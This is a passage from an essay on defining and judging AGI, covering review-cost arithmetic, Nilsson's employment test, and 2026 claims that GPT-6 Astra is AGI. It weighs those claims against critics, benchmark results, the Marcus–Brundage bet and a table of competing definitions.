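If the model succeeds 74% of the time, trying it once would make her about 1.8 times as fast. Even a model that never failed would make her only about 3.6 times as fast if she still checked everything. The review times may be too long, since they come from experts grading a task for the first time. Firms also spend time checking human work. But a large speed-up requires people to stop checking most of the output, and a system that needs constant checking hardly counts as "highly autonomous".

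Whether an employer can stop checking a model's work depends on how bad its worst mistakes are. Experts rated about 3% of the GPT-5 work that lost its comparison as catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. That is about one in 55 of all tasks. Reviewing a task costs about $86. If a review catches every catastrophe, skipping it saves money only when a catastrophe costs less than about $4,700.

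For work in which such a mistake costs $1 million, the rate of these mistakes would have to fall to about one task in 11,600. That would take nearly eight years if the rate halved every year, or about two and a half years if it halved every four months. During that time, the system might already do better work than most professionals on an average day.

Regulation can add further delays. Suppose that in 2029 a system can do the whole job of an insurance claims handler. Her employer spends a year testing it, the regulator takes two more years to allow decisions without a human signature, and the company then waits another two for its software contract to expire. The system meets Nilsson's standard for that job in 2029 but doesn't meet a standard based on actual replacement until 2034.

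Nilsson's version avoids most of this delay in principle, because it requires only the ability. But someone still has to show that the ability exists. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out customers, colleagues and confidential files, and the most convincing way to test those parts of a job is to let the system do the job. A hospital that won't let a system treat patients can't find out whether the system would treat them well, so slow adoption can also delay proof of the ability.

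### Why people still prefer this test

Tests that stand in for general intelligence have a poor record. MIRI recalls that in 1958 leading researchers thought a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect, and that in 1976 the mathematician I.J. Good thought grandmaster-level chess would bring machines very close to "ultra-intelligence". Computers later beat the best players but could do nothing else. Google's early self-driving cars relied on detailed maps of almost every road, a shortcut that researchers in the 1960s might not have foreseen. MIRI considered four tests and ranked the employment test as the most demanding, above the coffee test and earning a university degree. It leaned towards the employment test as a working definition.

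The test is hard to pass with a shortcut because it covers so many jobs. A developer can find a trick for chess, but would need thousands of different tricks to cover nursing, plumbing, bookkeeping and every other job. The result also matters to people with no interest in theories of intelligence, because it bears directly on their wages and job prospects.

Mazeika and colleagues go further, arguing that a system able to do all current remote work, without having trained too closely on those tasks, would probably have general skills and could learn new jobs as they appeared. A pocket calculator, by contrast, replaced human calculators but couldn't do the jobs those people took next. The condition about training matters because a company with enough money could build a separate specialized system for each existing job. To rule that out, a tester could invent a new job after the system is trained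 and see how long it takes to become good at it.

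## Has AGI already arrived?

In September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, or was arriving, with GPT-6 Astra. Neither proposed a test, but Astra is a single system with many published results, so anyone can compare it with each definition of AGI.

### The declarations

Such claims predate Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language may be an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that predicting the next word well takes so much knowledge of the world that a model which masters it can attempt almost anything. That year, Microsoft researchers also published a 154-page paper on GPT-4 called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says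 'We've achieved AGI.'* that many critics thought the paper hyped GPT-4 for commercial reasons, and that even Sam Altman called the model "still flawed, still limited".

In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California, San Diego, argued in a comment in *Nature* that language models already have human-level intelligence. They said that general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, cover every ability or resemble a human mind. This is a fair objection to some definitions, since no person is good at everything. But people can usually learn some of a skill they lack and retain it, which current models mostly can't do.

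Mark Gubrud, who coined the term "AGI", claimed in March that AGI had arrived. Having coined the term doesn't make him the judge of what meets it, and his claim is hard to reconcile with his own 1997 definition. Language models may have the general knowledge his definition requires, but the factories and armies he wrote about need people for many tasks that no AI system can yet do.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made his first declaration the same month, on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman's test was whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought AI could do this now, and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. He also put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. An AI could pass Fridman's test with a single well-timed hit app and very little general ability. Huang was also describing what an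 agent might do, not a company that one had built.

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, Greg Brockman told reporters that people might look back on this period, and perhaps this model, as the time when AGI was created. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said in an interview quoted by the AGI Society. Earlier in the year he had put himself at 70 to 80%. OpenAI made no such claim in its launch materials, and a few days later Brockman left open whether the AGI era had begun with this model, the last one or the next one, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

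Huang dropped his earlier qualifications on 6 September, when he wrote that "AGI has arrived". He said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more coming online next. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. On the same day as Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. Huang himself seems to attach little importance to the milestone, which TechSpot reports he called senseless on an earnings call.

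In August 2025, before Astra existed, the consultancy Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra meets the first of four stages. But it finds Astra "just barely" over the threshold for only two of the three abilities, with collaboration the weakest. The first stage requires a system to work well within a specific domain under close supervision, which leaves out most of what "general" usually means.

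### What the critics rely on

Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and called his post an attempt to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, according to Fortune (2026). Huang obviously does, which makes his word weaker evidence but doesn't show that he is wrong. Marcus's scientific objection is about robustness. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and was pleased that it builds explicit symbolic models of the games it plays, which he had wanted AI to do for nearly a decade. He said nobody knew how reliable that ability was outside the games, and expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

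Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales also doubts the breadth of Astra's abilities. He told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that he was confident Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do, though he had not tested it. His stronger point was about ARC-AGI-3, the game benchmark on which Astra had just scored between 62.7% and 99.9% depending on the harness. He said it measures how efficiently a system adapts and leaves out much of human intelligence. Walsh doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI.

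Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told the magazine she doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. If she is right about the definitions, nobody can establish whether Astra is AGI, which counts equally against Huang's certainty and against certainty that he is wrong.

Yann LeCun objects to language models in general, and his objection doesn't depend on any of Astra's results. He thinks a high score shows only that the test was too easy. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI and has used Astra, told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. This is a severe standard, since very few people could do everything that Goertzel can.

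Independent tests provide other evidence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Artificial Analysis's overall index, and did worse on customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. An unchanged score doesn't show whether a model is AGI, and Brockman allowed that the previous model might already have been, though one might expect the arrival of general intelligence to bring improvement almost everywhere.

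OpenAI changed some of its own figures after the launch. It lowered Astra's published hallucination rate, the share of answers in which it makes things up, from 4.2% to 2.0% and then changed it back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, blamed the changes on "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning a test with slightly different prompts or software until the score peaks. A peak score shows what a model can do at its best, but is less useful for predicting how it would perform in an office, where work can't be rerun until it goes well.

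### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra with tests of general intelligence proposed since 1950. It concluded that no generally accepted test exists.

Astra has been tested on many recent benchmarks. ARC Prize independently ran the tests on its own games, while OpenAI reported most of the other scores, including 97.6% on very hard mathematics, 72.6% on operating a computer and 41.4% on automating office workflows.

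The AGI Society marks the evidence for two of the older tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, as coming from earlier GPT models. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. A newer model can't be assumed to do everything an older one could, since Astra did worse than Sol on several tests. The imitation game is also weak evidence of generality. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman officially passed a version of it in 2014, though it could do very little besides chat.

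The AGI Society applies the same caution to OpenAI's proposed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to put it into a form a computer could check. So even if the proof holds up, it isn't evidence of what Astra can discover. The claim about Astra concerns a single machine, unlike Thompson's countdown.

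By then, nobody had tried Astra on some of the other proposed tests. The survey the AGI Society drew on includes Steve Wozniak's coffee test and Nils Nilsson's employment test, neither of which can be completed from a chat window.

Several groups have since given Astra something physical to do, and *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* records the results.

- Researchers at Stanford and Caltech let it direct a humanoid robot in a kitchen it hadn't seen before. The robot cleared away old cartons. When somebody asked for their medicine, it remembered the right drawer and fetched it. Astra chose the actions from a library of ready-made skills such as "pick" and "open drawer".
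- It drove a real car around a course of cones, one command at a time. It got 49% of the way on its first attempt and finished on its second, the only model to do so.
- Epoch AI showed models photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, some with deliberate mistakes, and asked them to find the mistakes or give the next step. Astra got 80% right. The best model ten months earlier had managed 28%.
- With a pair of robot arms, it put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but succeeded only 10% of the time at fitting parts together to within a millimetre or so.

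A robot that gets one insertion in ten right, with no second attempts, would correctly assemble a five-dowel table about once in 100,000 tries. Astra could tell from a photograph which dowel was in the wrong hole, but it couldn't insert the dowel itself.

### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus's main test comes from a bet he made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They chose ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

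| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel beyond its literal text; write accurate, engaging short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
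| The most capable people | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make Nobel-level scientific discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Ten separate systems can't share the work, though some tailoring to each task is allowed, with a suggested limit of $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A panel of judges will decide the outcome, which may take months. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in robot hardware.

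If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus picks. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even.

No judges have ruled on any task yet. On 3 September, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Business Today reports that within days, in his reply to Huang, he estimated that Astra had succeeded at one or two. The most likely candidates are video games, because of ARC-AGI-3, and mathematical proofs, because of Astra's work on Navier–Stokes, but neither is settled. The proof task, as later clarified, requires success on all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics.

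Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The scoring supports this objection, because passing takes a score of eight, which requires at least two of the four hardest tasks. A system that managed everything on the list expected of ordinary adults and experts would score six and fail. Hardly anyone alive has written both a prize-worthy novel and a prize-worthy screenplay, let alone made a Nobel-level discovery. The bet reasonably treats a high score as evidence for AGI without treating a low score as evidence against it. Marcus can use the list to show that Huang hasn't made his case, but a score of two doesn't show that Astra is less general than a typical adult, who might score three or four.

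### Astra against the definitions

The table gives the best evidence on whether Astra meets each of the main definitions and milestones. "Untested" means that nobody has run a test that could decide this.

| Definition or milestone | Best evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: breadth | Handles most subjects, writes software and operates computers | Met |
| Goertzel's book: solves varied problems, learns new ones, has some self-understanding | Learns new games; no agreed test of self-understanding | Untested |
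| Legg: what people can typically do | No agreed list of tasks; Legg calls a declaration premature | Untested |
| Morris and colleagues: "Competent" level | No full comparison with skilled adults | Untested |
| Burnell and colleagues: ten faculties | Good tests don't yet exist for all ten | Untested |
| Legg and Hutter: universal intelligence | Impossible to calculate exactly, and no score marks AGI | Untested |
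| Hassabis: the Einstein test | Astra has already read Einstein's answer | Untested |
| Kurzweil: hours of conversation as a human | Results only from earlier GPT models | Untested |
| Metaculus, weakly general | No reported run of all four tests | Untested |
| OpenAI's looser version: "generally smarter than humans" | Doesn't specify which humans, or smarter at what | Untested |
| ARC Prize: any human skill, learned as efficiently | 62.7% with the Standard harness | Not met |
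| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% in ten areas | Makes up an answer to 51% of the questions it can't answer correctly | Not met |
| Brockman, early 2026: almost any intellectual task on a computer | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use | Not met |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | 41.4% on multi-step office workflows | Not met |
| LEAP: beats top professionals in every desk job | 59.3% on realistic office tasks | Not met |
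| METR: expert work, including months-long projects | Reportedly finishes tasks of about a work-week | Not met |
| $100 billion in profits | OpenAI doesn't expect to break even until 2030 | Not met |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | One or two, by Marcus's count | Not met |
| Thompson: the median human, with a body | Can't reliably fit furniture parts together | Not met |
| Metaculus, general | Would have to build a detailed model car | Not met |
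| Gubrud, Nilsson and the AI Impacts surveys: physical work included | 10% at close-fitting insertion | Not met |

Breadth is the only standard that Astra clearly meets, and GPT-4 met it too. By that standard, AGI has arrived, but earlier than Huang claims.

Some of the failures are stronger evidence against AGI than others. The office benchmarks don't measure shares of the economy, and a person might not score 100% on them either, but a system that gets less than half of the available marks on multi-step workflows can't be "highly autonomous" at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports computer-use scores of 65.7% for Sol and 72.6% for Astra. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol, but gained only about a fifth of the marks that Sol had lost.

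The ARC Prize verdict depends on the harness. If the foundation accepted the 99.9% as the official score, the entry would change to "untested" rather than "met", because even a perfect score on the games wouldn't prove AGI.

Several of the definitions that compare a machine with ordinary or skilled adults (those of Legg, Morris and Burnell) are untested. They are also among those Astra is most likely to meet, since none requires a body or a Nobel-level discovery. Astra would probably still have trouble with learning. Forrester, which thinks AGI is here, says that what Astra learns in a session "dies with the run". Nobody can say how many adults Astra would beat until both take the same tests.

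### Should people stop using the term?

Researchers reach such different verdicts on the same system that some would rather abandon the term "AGI". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that the term creates an illusion of agreement. Two laboratories can both say they are building AGI while working towards different things, and neither has to defend its choice. They also argue that a vague goal makes for poor science, because no result can show that a project has missed it. They want researchers to set specific goals, and more people outside the field to help choose them.

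Johnson objects that OpenAI's charter, by defining AGI as doing most economically valuable work, favours the kinds of work that markets reward over things like care and ethical judgement. That is a choice about values, but it looks technical once it's part of a definition.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has questioned the idea behind the term AGI. People who study minds often see human intelligence as adapted to a particular body and way of life, so "general" may not describe even human intelligence. If so, AI companies are trying to copy a property that humans don't have. Altman recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Walsh agrees, but adds that OpenAI still needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money.

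Geoffrey Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, defends the term, replying that a vague target is clear from a distance and becomes disputed only as you approach it. A driver leaving Edinburgh can head for London without knowing exactly where London ends, and has to decide whether Watford counts only when she has nearly arrived. When Shane Legg put "artificial general intelligence" on the front page of DeepMind's first business plan in 2010, the term helped investors distinguish the company from those building spam filters and chess programs. No machine was close to meeting any of the definitions, so the differences between them didn't matter.

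This explains why the arguments have become so heated in 2026. But a dispute doesn't mean that AGI is near. Researchers were already arguing in 2023 about whether GPT-4 was an early AGI, and that model scored 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. The range of capabilities over which people disagree could be very wide, and AI might take many years to move through it.

Irving's reply also supports part of the critics' argument. A driver nearing the destination needs a more specific address than "London", and specific results likewise describe an existing system better than the term "AGI" does. A manager deciding whether to let Astra run the payroll unsupervised learns more from its 41.4% score on office workflows than from any ruling on whether it is AGI. The term is still useful for discussing systems much further from today's, if the speaker defines it when giving a date.

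In its charter, OpenAI promises to help a rival that comes close to building AGI first, and it would have to rewrite that promise if everyone stopped using the term "AGI". The promise can no longer apply if Brockman is right that OpenAI has already built AGI, because no rival can then be first. Otherwise it still applies, and someone will have to decide what counts as "close".
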